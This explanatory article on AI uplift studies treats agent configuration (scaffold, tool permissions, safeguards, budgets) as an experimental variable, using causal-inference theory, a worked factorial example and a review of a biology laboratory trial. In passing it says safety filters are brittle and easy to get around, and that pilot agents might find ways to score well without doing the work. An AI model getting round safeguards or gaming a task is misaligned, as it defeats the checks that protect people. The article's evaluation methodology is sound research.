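# Tool access and scaffold choice as experimental variables in studies of how much AI agents help people

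## What an uplift study measures and what an agent's configuration contains

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison. A human uplift study measures this change with a randomized trial or a similar design. Researchers have to state the comparison because people always have some other help available. A model that adds a great deal for someone with only a textbook may add little for someone with a search engine. Uplift can also be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these studies, call the name a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

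In the simplest design, researchers recruit novices and randomly assign each person to one of two groups, called arms. One arm may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and an AI system. Everyone gets the same task and the same number of hours, and graders score each person's work. If 30 of 100 people finish the task with the internet alone and 45 of 100 finish it with the AI as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI, within the usual statistical error.

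In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran a small, harmless study of this kind called *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet. The Claude team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took 181 minutes and the other team took 361, according to *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026).

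These numbers are weak evidence. The members of each team worked together, so the experiment has in effect one observation per arm. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and losing it may have slowed the internet-only team more than it would slow people who never had it. The organizers biased the comparison in the opposite direction by giving that team a hint after watching it fail for a long time to connect to the robot. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger experiment, which randomly assigned AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks beyond the apprentices' training, access raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points.

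### Why evaluators put people in the test

Most AI evaluations don't involve human participants. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its output, and anyone can rerun it the day a new model appears. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive. One university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't test some other model, as if that wouldn't require recruiting new participants.

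Safety evaluators run uplift studies despite the difficulty because they want to know whether someone with little training could do something dangerous with a model's help that the same person couldn't do with a search engine. Benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to what happens when people use a system. Seven of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed focused on this sort of worst-case misuse, in biology, cybersecurity and elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

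The robot dog experiment shows that testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing people who use it. Before the 2025 experiment, the organizers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, then the current model, could do the tasks by itself. It couldn't, because it got stuck connecting to the robot. A test of the model alone would therefore have found almost no ability, yet the team that worked with it finished the shared tasks in half the time. Testing a model alone can also overstate how much it helps, since a model may score highly on an exam and still give answers that a novice cannot use.

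Researchers do not all agree that "uplift" names one measurable thing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the notion is ill-defined until researchers describe the actor and the actor's motives and resources. It recommends recording success at many points along a task over testing for uplift as a single yes or no. Organizations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI rarely uses it, and has used it for changes in a model's own performance between versions, with no human in the measurement.

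### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools in a loop, while a chatbot replies in text. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and decides when it stops.

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, follows one short request, "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should. Before sending the request to the model, the scaffold assembles a prompt around it. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the prompt in OpenAI's equivalent product contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and then the user's message.

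The model reads all this and generates either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, in this case to run the tests. The model cannot run anything itself. As *Memorix* (2026) describes, the software intercepts the request instead of returning it to the user, executes it, and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. With the error messages now in its input, the model requests a search for the relevant file, then the file's contents, then an edit, then another run of the tests, and each result comes back the same way. The loop ends and control returns to the user when the model produces a message with no tool request.

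One request can set off hundreds of these steps. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, and early instructions may get lost.

With a chatbot, the participant does the scaffold's job by hand. Anthropic's *Glossary* contrasts agentic coding with assistants that return "text you must apply yourself", and for a novice, applying it can be most of the work. The novice has to install the right software, save the code in the right place, run it, recognize that something has gone wrong, copy the full error back to the chatbot and put the correction where it belongs. A beginner can fail at any of these steps even when the model's answers are correct. An agent that can run code and edit files takes over all of them. The novice still has to say what they want, answer any permission requests, and judge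 whether the result is right.

Those remaining jobs still take skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with twelve for experts. Novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5 to 7%. Nobody randomized these users, and a model rated their expertise by reading the transcripts, so the figures don't show how much an agent would add for a given novice. They do suggest that giving an agent every permission won't make novices and experts equal.

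Novices are most vulnerable when checking the agent's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for the same data-science assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. With so few people, this is only a hint, but it matters for scoring because a study that counts finished work and one that counts correct work could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

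Anthropic returned to the robot dog in 2026. Ilie and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, inside the company's coding agent, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and moves to the next task. The agent finished the four shared tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the human team that had used Claude, though it still couldn't steer the ball back. Because the model was newer and the human did almost nothing, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the speedup came from each change.

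### The parts of a configuration

"Access to AI" in a study's summary thus stands for a bundle of settings. A configuration is the model version, scaffold, tool access, system prompt, safeguards and budget that a participant receives, taken together. Tool access means the actions an agent may take, and it is really a set of separate permissions. Each part could change a participant's result:

- A newer model version may handle a step that the older one left to the participant. In a pilot by the evaluation nonprofit METR, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer of two Claude models needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older one reached in eight.
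- The scaffold can help or hinder the same model. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside an agent framework than without it, probably because the framework encouraged it to launch many parallel subtasks in an unfamiliar environment.
- Permission to run code means that the agent can find and correct an error before the participant ever sees it.
- Permission to edit files spares the participant from copying text into the wrong place.
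- Permission to browse gives the agent facts that its training lacked, along with whatever is wrong on the pages it finds.
- A connection to an outside service, such as a database or a specialist program, may supply a step that neither the participant nor the model could do.
- Approval prompts, which make the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts, give an attentive participant a chance to catch a mistake and leave a confused one stuck.
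- The system prompt, the standing instructions that come ahead of anything the participant types, can make the agent terse or thorough, and a novice may need the explanation that a terse agent leaves out.
- Safeguards, meaning refusal training and filters that stop a system from answering or acting on some requests, may end one participant's attempt and merely delay another who goes on to find the answer elsewhere.
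- A short time budget may run out while the participant is still learning to use the agent.
- A small token budget (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) may cut off a long task or leave the model less room to reason.

The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. *SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as everything in an agent except the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the system prompt is part of the scaffold. Listing the prompt separately makes sense for an experiment because a researcher can change one line of it without changing the code. However, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, warns that without a shared vocabulary researchers can't trace a difference in behavior to a particular design choice, and may mistake the effect of a scaffold for the ability of a model.

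Permissions are also more complicated than on or off. In Bolin's example, the agent has a web search tool but outside web access is turned off, so a report that lists only "web search enabled" would leave readers unsure what the agent could reach. The same product's file and network restrictions apply to its own command-line tool but not to tools from outside services. Anthropic notes that its coding agent's starting mode depends on the software version and, for older versions, on the user's subscription, so two participants who change nothing may see different numbers of approval prompts. People also differ in how they respond to those prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an Anthropic study, states that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users do so more often.

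Small changes to an agent's configuration can have visible effects. In April 2026, after users complained that its coding agent had got worse, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. When engineers tested the prompt line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The underlying models had not changed. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues of seeing many more refusals "from the same exact model".

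A configuration also limits elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Engineers do this work when a model is tested alone, and they can rewrite a prompt many times. In an uplift study, participants do much of this work, and some of them have never used such a tool. Most of the experts whose views *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) collected thought that participants in safety studies should have AI training or already know the tools. The paper suggests training both arms, so that training doesn't become a difference between them, and testing any custom interface beforehand, because a clumsy one can hinder participants.

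Which configuration a study should test depends on what the result is for. One interviewee of Paskov and colleagues complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it. The ordinary product with its default settings suits a study of current performance. An evaluator worried about later performance has reason to choose wide permissions, a well-built scaffold and trained participants, and will probably measure a larger uplift. If the configuration changes before the last participant finishes, it is unclear what the study has measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", but a three-month trial on a commercial product may have tested more than one.

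## How experimental theory treats a configuration that can vary

A trial that ends up testing several configurations under one name has an old statistical problem. The same problem arises when medical researchers compare surgery with radiation, because patients in the surgery group have different surgeons. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely what goes wrong in such a comparison and what a researcher can still learn from it.

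### Potential outcomes and hidden versions

The theory rests on potential outcomes, an idea that *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) traces to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923. For example, Ana, a novice in an uplift study, has two potential outcomes: Y(1), her result if she gets the agent, and Y(0), her result if she doesn't. The agent's effect on Ana is the difference between them, which nobody can observe because she is in only one arm. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average effect for the group, because each arm's average estimates what all the participants would average under that condition.

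All this works only if Y(1) has a single value for Ana. Rubin called this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption. It requires that one person's result not depend on what other participants receive, and that the treatment have no hidden versions that would lead to different results. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, study what happens when hidden versions exist, using surgeons as their main example. If a patient would recover under one surgeon and die under another, that patient has no single outcome "under surgery". The assumption matters for interpreting randomized trials too, although researchers tend to mention it only in observational work.

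"Access to an agent" easily breaks the assumption that each participant has only one potential outcome under each treatment. Suppose Ana would fail with an agent that can only write code but succeed with one that can also run it, because the second agent would catch an error that she would miss. If the study plan specifies only "access to an agent", Ana has two values of Y(1). Any other part of the configuration could split her outcome in the same way. Participants can get different versions without anyone intending it, as when a product's approval settings depend on the user's subscription. The control arm has versions too, since some search engines put an AI-written answer above their results.

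One remedy is to count each version as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan write Y(a, k) for the result under treatment a delivered by means k. Ana's result with "an agent" has two values, but her result with "an agent, basic scaffold, no code execution" has only one. To apply this, researchers write down the configuration and give everyone in the arm the same one. The drawback is that a study with several versions has fewer people for each.

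No one can write down everything about a piece of software. By the usual standard, which *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives, a description is detailed enough if the remaining differences between versions don't meaningfully change the effect. The color of a button probably meets this standard, but a line in the system prompt may not, since one such line lowered the score of Anthropic's coding agent on an evaluation by 3%. VanderWeele and Hernan add that a difference can be irrelevant to one outcome and relevant to another. For example, approval prompts might leave the number of finished tasks unchanged but reduce the number of wrong answers that participants hand in. A researcher who measured only completion would then wrongly treat the prompts as irrelevant.

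Chance in the model's output doesn't make the treatment ill-defined. The same configuration may give Ana a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, allows each person a distribution of outcomes instead of a single value. The treatment is therefore well defined if Ana has the same chance of success every time she receives the configuration, and a difference counts as a hidden version if it changes that chance.

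### What a mixed comparison still identifies

Suppose the participants in a trial used a mixture of configurations and nobody recorded which. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that, even without data on versions, the ordinary comparison of averages estimates a well-defined quantity. It is the average result if everyone were assigned to the treatment and received whichever version they would have received under the study's arrangements, minus the corresponding average for the control. A randomized trial needs no adjustment for factors that influence both who gets treated and which version they get, because chance alone decides who gets treated. In an observational study, the researcher would have to adjust for such factors, for example a patient's health plan.

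VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment together with a specified version a "regime", and a treatment together with the unknown rule that hands out versions a "policy". A trial that randomizes access to "an agent" identifies the effect of a policy. The result holds for those participants under that rule but may not hold under a different one, such as at a company where every account has code execution turned on. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that even the claim that a treatment beats the control on average always refers to the current rule. If few people receive the most effective version, the average will be a poor guide to what that version can do.

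Medicine has a good reason to measure the average result across surgeons. The best surgeon can't operate on everyone, so a health service needs to know how patients do with the surgeons it has. This reason is weaker for software, because anyone can copy a better scaffold once someone publishes it, and the mixture of versions behind a published average can change within weeks.

### Three quantities that a study might estimate

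An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. It specifies whose performance is measured, with what system, and against what comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers fix the estimand before collecting data, because otherwise they can switch to another quantity after seeing the results. In studies of agents, most of the ambiguity is in how to define the system, and at least three definitions are reasonable.

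Present-use uplift is the change in novices' performance when they have what novices would use today, usually ordinary products with default settings. In VanderWeele and Hernan's terms, this is the effect of a policy.

Best-configuration uplift is the change when novices have the strongest configuration they could plausibly obtain. Most disagreement will be about what counts as "plausibly". A free scaffold that a novice can install from a public page surely counts, but one that a laboratory's engineers built over two months doesn't, unless somebody is likely to release something similar. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, many techniques for getting more out of a model are within reach of moderately sophisticated actors, especially when developers publish the model's weights. The definition should also include the user's skill. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026),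 which uses the same 16 interviews as the group's work on governance, an expert at an AI company expects little uplift for a complete novice who has never used generative AI, though the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

A component effect is the change when one setting differs and everything else stays the same. Both groups have an agent, so estimating this effect doesn't require an arm without AI. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Human Tool*, with 32 participants. Their two systems used the same model, model settings, interface, memory handling, specialist tools, and limits on time and turns. They differed only in whether the agent could call on the person for input, as it would call on a tool. Each participant used both systems on comparable tasks, in a balanced order. This design reduces noise from differences between people, but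 it suits short tasks better than ones where people learn a lot the first time.

Letting participants choose their own tools is an advantage when measuring present-use uplift. Many novices will never find the setting that turns on code execution, and that is part of what the study is meant to measure. If the researcher forces everyone onto one product, the result may no longer describe ordinary use. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a similar point about breastfeeding. After starting, some mothers continue for months and others stop early, and mothers whom a program assigned to start might follow a different pattern from mothers who chose to. Infant weight could then differ between the two cases even though all the mothers "started breastfeeding".

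Letting participants choose whether to use a tool biases a comparison meant to measure a component effect. In a hypothetical study of 100 participants, half are experienced with computers. Code execution raises everyone's chance of success by 5 points, from 50% to 55% for the experienced participants and from 10% to 15% for the rest. If 80% of the experienced participants and 20% of the others turn it on, 47% of those with it on succeed, compared with 18% of those with it off. The tool accounts for only 5 points of that 29-point gap, and the rest arises because experienced participants are more likely to turn it on.

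A researcher who had measured experience could correct for it. VanderWeele and Hernan consider it legitimate to compare versions if, after adjustment for what was measured, people with different versions are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. But people who go looking for a hidden setting probably also differ from others in patience and curiosity, which few studies measure, and randomizing the setting removes this problem.

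Even in a randomized study, an agent with permission to run code may never do so if the participant's request doesn't require it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the effect of being assigned to a treatment (the intent-to-treat effect) from the effect among people who use the treatment when assigned to it, and recommends reporting both. A small effect of offering code execution could mean that running code doesn't help or that the agent rarely ran any, and researchers could tell which by checking the agent's logs.

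### A worked example with two settings

A factorial design varies two or more factors at once and tests their combinations. Two factors with two levels each give four combinations, or cells. Agricultural researchers developed these designs for crop experiments, and Dasgupta and colleagues say that social, behavioral and biomedical researchers have made little use of them.

The numbers in this example are invented. Novices attempt a task, and 20% of those in a control arm without AI succeed. Four other arms get agents that use the same model, and each arm has a different combination of scaffold (basic or better) and code execution (available or not).

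| Agent arm | Success | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold, no code execution | 25% | 5 points |
| Better scaffold, no code execution | 28% | 8 points |
| Basic scaffold, code execution | 35% | 15 points |
| Better scaffold, code execution | 60% | 40 points |

The model is the same in every row, but a study that happened to use the first configuration would report 5 points of uplift, while one that used the last would report 40.

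A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. Code execution adds 10 percentage points with the basic scaffold (from 25% to 35%) and 32 with the better one (from 28% to 60%), so its main effect is 21. The better scaffold adds 3 percentage points without code execution and 25 with it, so its main effect is 14.

The interaction is how much one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. Code execution adds 32 points in one case and 10 in the other, so the interaction is 22 points. The scaffold's effects, 25 and 3 points, give the same difference. Dasgupta and colleagues define the interaction as half of this, 11 points, because they express every effect as the average of half the cells minus the average of the other half. Both conventions are valid, but a report should state which one it uses.

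A researcher who changes one thing at a time misses the interaction. Starting from the weakest agent, code execution alone adds 10 points and the better scaffold alone adds 3. Adding those gains together predicts a 38% success rate with both, but the actual rate is 60%, and the 22-point difference is the interaction. A plausible explanation is that the better scaffold gets its advantage by reading the results of the code and trying again, which it can't do if the code never runs.

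Main effects also need careful reading when the interaction is this large. The 21-point gain from code execution is an average over a population in which half the people have each scaffold, and no participant gains that amount. That even split is a policy in the sense above, and it may not exist anywhere.

The three estimands now have different values. Best-configuration uplift is 40 points if novices could plausibly get the better scaffold and code execution. Present-use uplift is 8.5 points if 90% of novices use the weakest configuration, 10% use the strongest, and their choices are unrelated to skill. The component effect of code execution is 10 or 32 points, depending on the scaffold, and the average of 21 is useful mainly as a summary.

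### How many people each comparison needs

Small differences need many more participants than large ones. For two arms, the standard approximation for the number of people per arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The 7.85 comes from two conventions: a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 20% against 25% the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per arm. For 20% against 60% it gives 20.

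The variances of the four agent cells add up to 0.857. A main effect averages two differences, so its variance is a quarter of that sum divided by the number of people per cell. Dasgupta and colleagues derive the full formula, which also subtracts a term for how much the effect varies from person to person. Nobody can estimate that term, and leaving it out errs on the side of recruiting too many people. The tool effect therefore needs 7.85 × 0.857 ÷ 4 ÷ 0.21², which rounds up to 39 people per cell. The interaction is a difference of differences, so its variance uses the whole sum rather than a quarter of it, and it needs 7.85 × 0.857 ÷ 0.22², or 139 people per cell.

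| Comparison | Difference | People per arm or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent against control | 5 points | about 1,090 | about 2,180 |
| Strongest agent against control | 40 points | 20 | 40 |
| Code execution, main effect | 21 points | 39 | 156 |
| Scaffold, main effect | 14 points | 86 | 344 |
| Interaction | 22 points | 139 | 556 |

The approximation is rough for very small arms, and an exact test of the 40-point difference would need a few more than 20 per arm. The totals for the last three rows leave out the control arm, which those comparisons don't use.

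Detecting the interaction takes more than three times as many people as detecting the tool effect, even though the interaction is slightly larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the rule that testing an interaction requires about four times the sample of a main effect. The rule applies when the two effects are equally large, but interactions are often smaller. With an interaction of 11 points and the same spread of results, the study would need 556 people per cell, or more than 2,200 altogether. The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI, which would raise every sample size in the table by about 70%.

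Real studies are much smaller than this. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants. A study that split 110 people evenly between the control and the weakest agent would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point uplift, while the same study with the strongest agent would detect the 40-point uplift almost every time. Two competent teams could therefore study the same model with the same number of people and publish opposite conclusions only because their agents differed in scaffold and one permission.

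A small study can still reveal how a configuration helps or hinders people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends taking measurements during the task and recording how participants used the system. If participants without code execution all stall at the step where a program has to run, 20 careful observations may reveal the reason better than 500 final scores. But these observations don't measure the size of the effect, and ten measurements of one person provide less information about it than one measurement of each of ten people. Somebody deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would want to know the size of the effect as well as the reason for it.

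### Choosing which configurations to test

A configuration has many more than two settings, and even five settings with two levels each make 32 combinations. The number of participants need not grow in proportion, because each participant counts toward every main effect. With 160 people split evenly among the 32 combinations, each main effect compares 80 people with 80 others. The workload does grow, because researchers must build and check 32 versions of the agent. Some versions may make no sense, such as one that has a scaffold designed around running code but isn't allowed to run any.

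A fractional factorial runs only a chosen part of the combinations, which can make some effects impossible to separate. Suppose the worked example had a third setting, web browsing, which would bring the number of combinations to eight. A researcher runs four of them, turning browsing on when code execution and the better scaffold are both present or both absent, and off otherwise. Suppose also that browsing has no effect. The two cells with browsing have success rates of 25% and 60%, which average 42.5%. The two without it have 28% and 35%, which average 31.5%. Browsing appears to add 11 percentage points, but all of that difference is the interaction between the other two settings, measured on Dasgupta and colleagues' scale. No analysis of these four cells can separate the effect of browsing from that interaction.

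Running a larger fraction of the combinations is safer. With five settings, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations lets researchers separate all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another. These effects are mixed only with interactions among three or four settings, which researchers usually assume to be small. That assumption is somewhat doubtful for agents, because a scaffold, a tool and a token budget might well all have to be adequate before any of them helps.

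Another way to shorten the list is to run the agent without people first. Such pilots are cheap enough to cover all 32 combinations many times, and tests of agents alone show that tools and scaffolds can matter a great deal. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests using agents as extra participants in pilot studies. The agents could expose fragile tasks, or ways to score well without doing the work, before anyone is recruited. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently from people, and treat them only as an aid to study design.

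This caution applies especially to choosing arms. A pilot ranks configurations by what the agent can do alone, but the trial needs those that help a novice most. Approval prompts and explanatory replies act on the person using the agent, so an agent-only pilot can't detect their value. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, the model failed to connect to the robot on its own, yet the team that used it worked twice as fast. It seems reasonable to use pilots to remove configurations that don't function and to identify tools the task requires. Settings that change what the participant sees or decides should stay in the trial regardless of the pilot's results.

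A team with resources for only two or three arms has to choose them based on the estimand. For best-configuration uplift, the obvious choice is to compare the strongest obtainable agent with a control, which in the example also takes by far the fewest resources. Adding an arm with default settings would help show how much the result depends on the configuration. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets reporting standards for tests of models alone, similarly calls for results under major variations, such as different tools or levels of safeguards, or an open statement that nobody tested them. One reason it gives is that evaluators have incentives to report only the conditions that favor their hypothesis.

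### How one fixed setting understates or overstates uplift

A configuration understates or overstates uplift only relative to an estimand. Most of the errors below concern best-configuration uplift, because safety decisions tend to depend on it.

Withholding a tool is the simplest way to understate how much an agent helps. In the example, taking code execution away from the better scaffold reduces uplift from 40 points to 8. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the general case, in which a study finds no effect because the system's abilities don't match the demands of the task. Readers may attribute such a result to the model when the study's tool restrictions caused it.

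An ill-matched scaffold similarly reduces uplift, in the example from 40 points to 15. The scaffold can be a poor match for the model, as when a framework pushed Claude Opus 4.5 into launching parallel subtasks that didn't suit it, or for the person using it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used an AI system that handled video, voice and text, and found that its interface, which was less refined than those of public products, made some of the study's problems worse. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, participants may not realize that they can upload pictures of their work and ask what went wrong. If none of them do, that feature adds nothing to the measured result. Participants can also rely too much on the AI and forget that they have the internet.

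Low token budgets cut off the runs that need the most correction, and those may be the ones where an agent is worth having. They can also make a good scaffold look bad, because a scaffold that plans, tests and retries will use more tokens than one that answers once.

If an agent stops for approval 60 times in a four-hour session and the participant takes a minute to respond each time, the delays use up a quarter of the session. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that when the AI is better at a task than the person, making the person coordinate the work adds delay and inconsistency. Whether these delays lead a study to understate how much the agent helps depends on whom the study is about. A careful employee will face the same prompts at work, but someone with bad intentions would probably turn them off.

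Expert tuning can lead a trial to overstate uplift. If engineers spend weeks writing a system prompt for the exact task in the trial, and the prompt warns the agent about every mistake a beginner makes, part of the measured uplift is help from the engineers. Researchers can check whether someone without knowledge of the subject could have written or found the prompt. They can also tune the agent on different tasks from those in the trial. Still, published prompts and scaffolds spread quickly, so a configuration that is unavailable to novices when the trial begins may be available to them by the time the results appear.

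The same effect occurs when only the AI arm gets extra help, such as training that happens to teach something about the subject. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that people with several models can have one check another's work, which may raise their scores. This is realistic, since members of the public can use more than one product, but a developer assessing the risk of one model can't then attribute the result to that model.

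Safeguards are the most contested case. Developers who want to measure the most that a model could contribute may give participants a version that doesn't refuse. If real users would face refusals, the trial overstates what they could do. The argument for removing safeguards anyway is that real users may get around them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes many existing safeguards as brittle and relatively easy to get around, and it warns that leaving them on can produce misplaced confidence. But getting around a filter takes some skill, and it uses time that a novice could have spent on the task. The disagreement is partly about facts, and a trial could address it by randomizing participants to versions with and without safeguards. The difference would be a component effect, the amount of uplift that the safeguards prevent for people like those in the study. Even the version without safeguards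 may not show the most that the model could contribute, because retraining a model to stop refusing sometimes makes it worse at other things.

The same study can overestimate an agent's help in one way and underestimate it in another. If participants get a model without refusals but the agent can't run code, the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a determined novice could do with the public product. The researchers would need another arm with one of those settings changed to find out how much that setting matters.

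## Trials in which novices received one fixed set of AI tools

In the largest trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025. It gave half of them the internet and the other half the internet plus a set of AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Some commentators concluded that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach, and others that the models of mid-2025 were too weak to help. The models may also have lacked a tool they needed, but the trial had no extra arm with different tools to test this.

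### What participants in the laboratory trial could use

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they lacked practical experience more than academic knowledge. They worked alone and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

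The organizers described only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

| Resource | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, videos, research databases, online textbooks | Yes | Yes |
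| Forums and social media | Reading only | Reading only |
| Email, messaging and chatrooms | Blocked | Blocked |
| Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Blocked | Yes, with safety classifiers off |
| AI from other vendors | Blocked | Blocked |
| Code execution and agent modes in the permitted AI products | Blocked | Not reported |

Switching off the safety classifiers (filters) leaves a model's refusal training in place. Before randomization, all participants took four hours of training in using AI, including writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented answers. The study supplied laptops and phones for use only during sessions, and participants agreed not to study the tasks at home.

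People in the AI arm could switch between models or use several at once. The organizers added two new models as the vendors released them. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the text generated, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. The trial therefore measured the average effect of a set of models from which participants chose, and the result can't be attributed to any one model.

The last row of the table shows the most important omission about tool access. Hong and colleagues don't report whether the chat products could run code, edit files or work as agents, although they list the permitted model families and blocked sites in detail and report that participants could upload images. The study's laptops were Chromebooks, which mostly run software in a web browser. If a model wrote a program but couldn't run it, the participant would have had to find somewhere to run it, which would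 be hard for a novice.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk or applying it to models with additional scaffolding and tools, such as friendlier interfaces or connections to automated laboratory equipment. The trial did not measure best-configuration uplift, as defined in the previous section. It also did not measure present-use uplift, because the public products, unlike the models in the trial, have their classifiers on.

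### What the laboratory trial found

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

In the top row, four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, so two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the order. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying). If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favor about 6% of the time. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% with AI, 62% without) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because the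 people who stayed in one arm may differ from those who stayed in the other.

Few people completed the harder tasks, so after seeing the data the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model uses the result on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in individual skill. With it, the researchers estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). That range runs from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

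The researchers also measured partial progress by dividing the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of participants reached the step in the AI arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, but it does suggest that AI helped people get started and keep going. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

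### Errors at a step done on a computer

DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI arm had a lower success rate. In its first step, which involves no laboratory work, participants choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decide how to join them. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for this task. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

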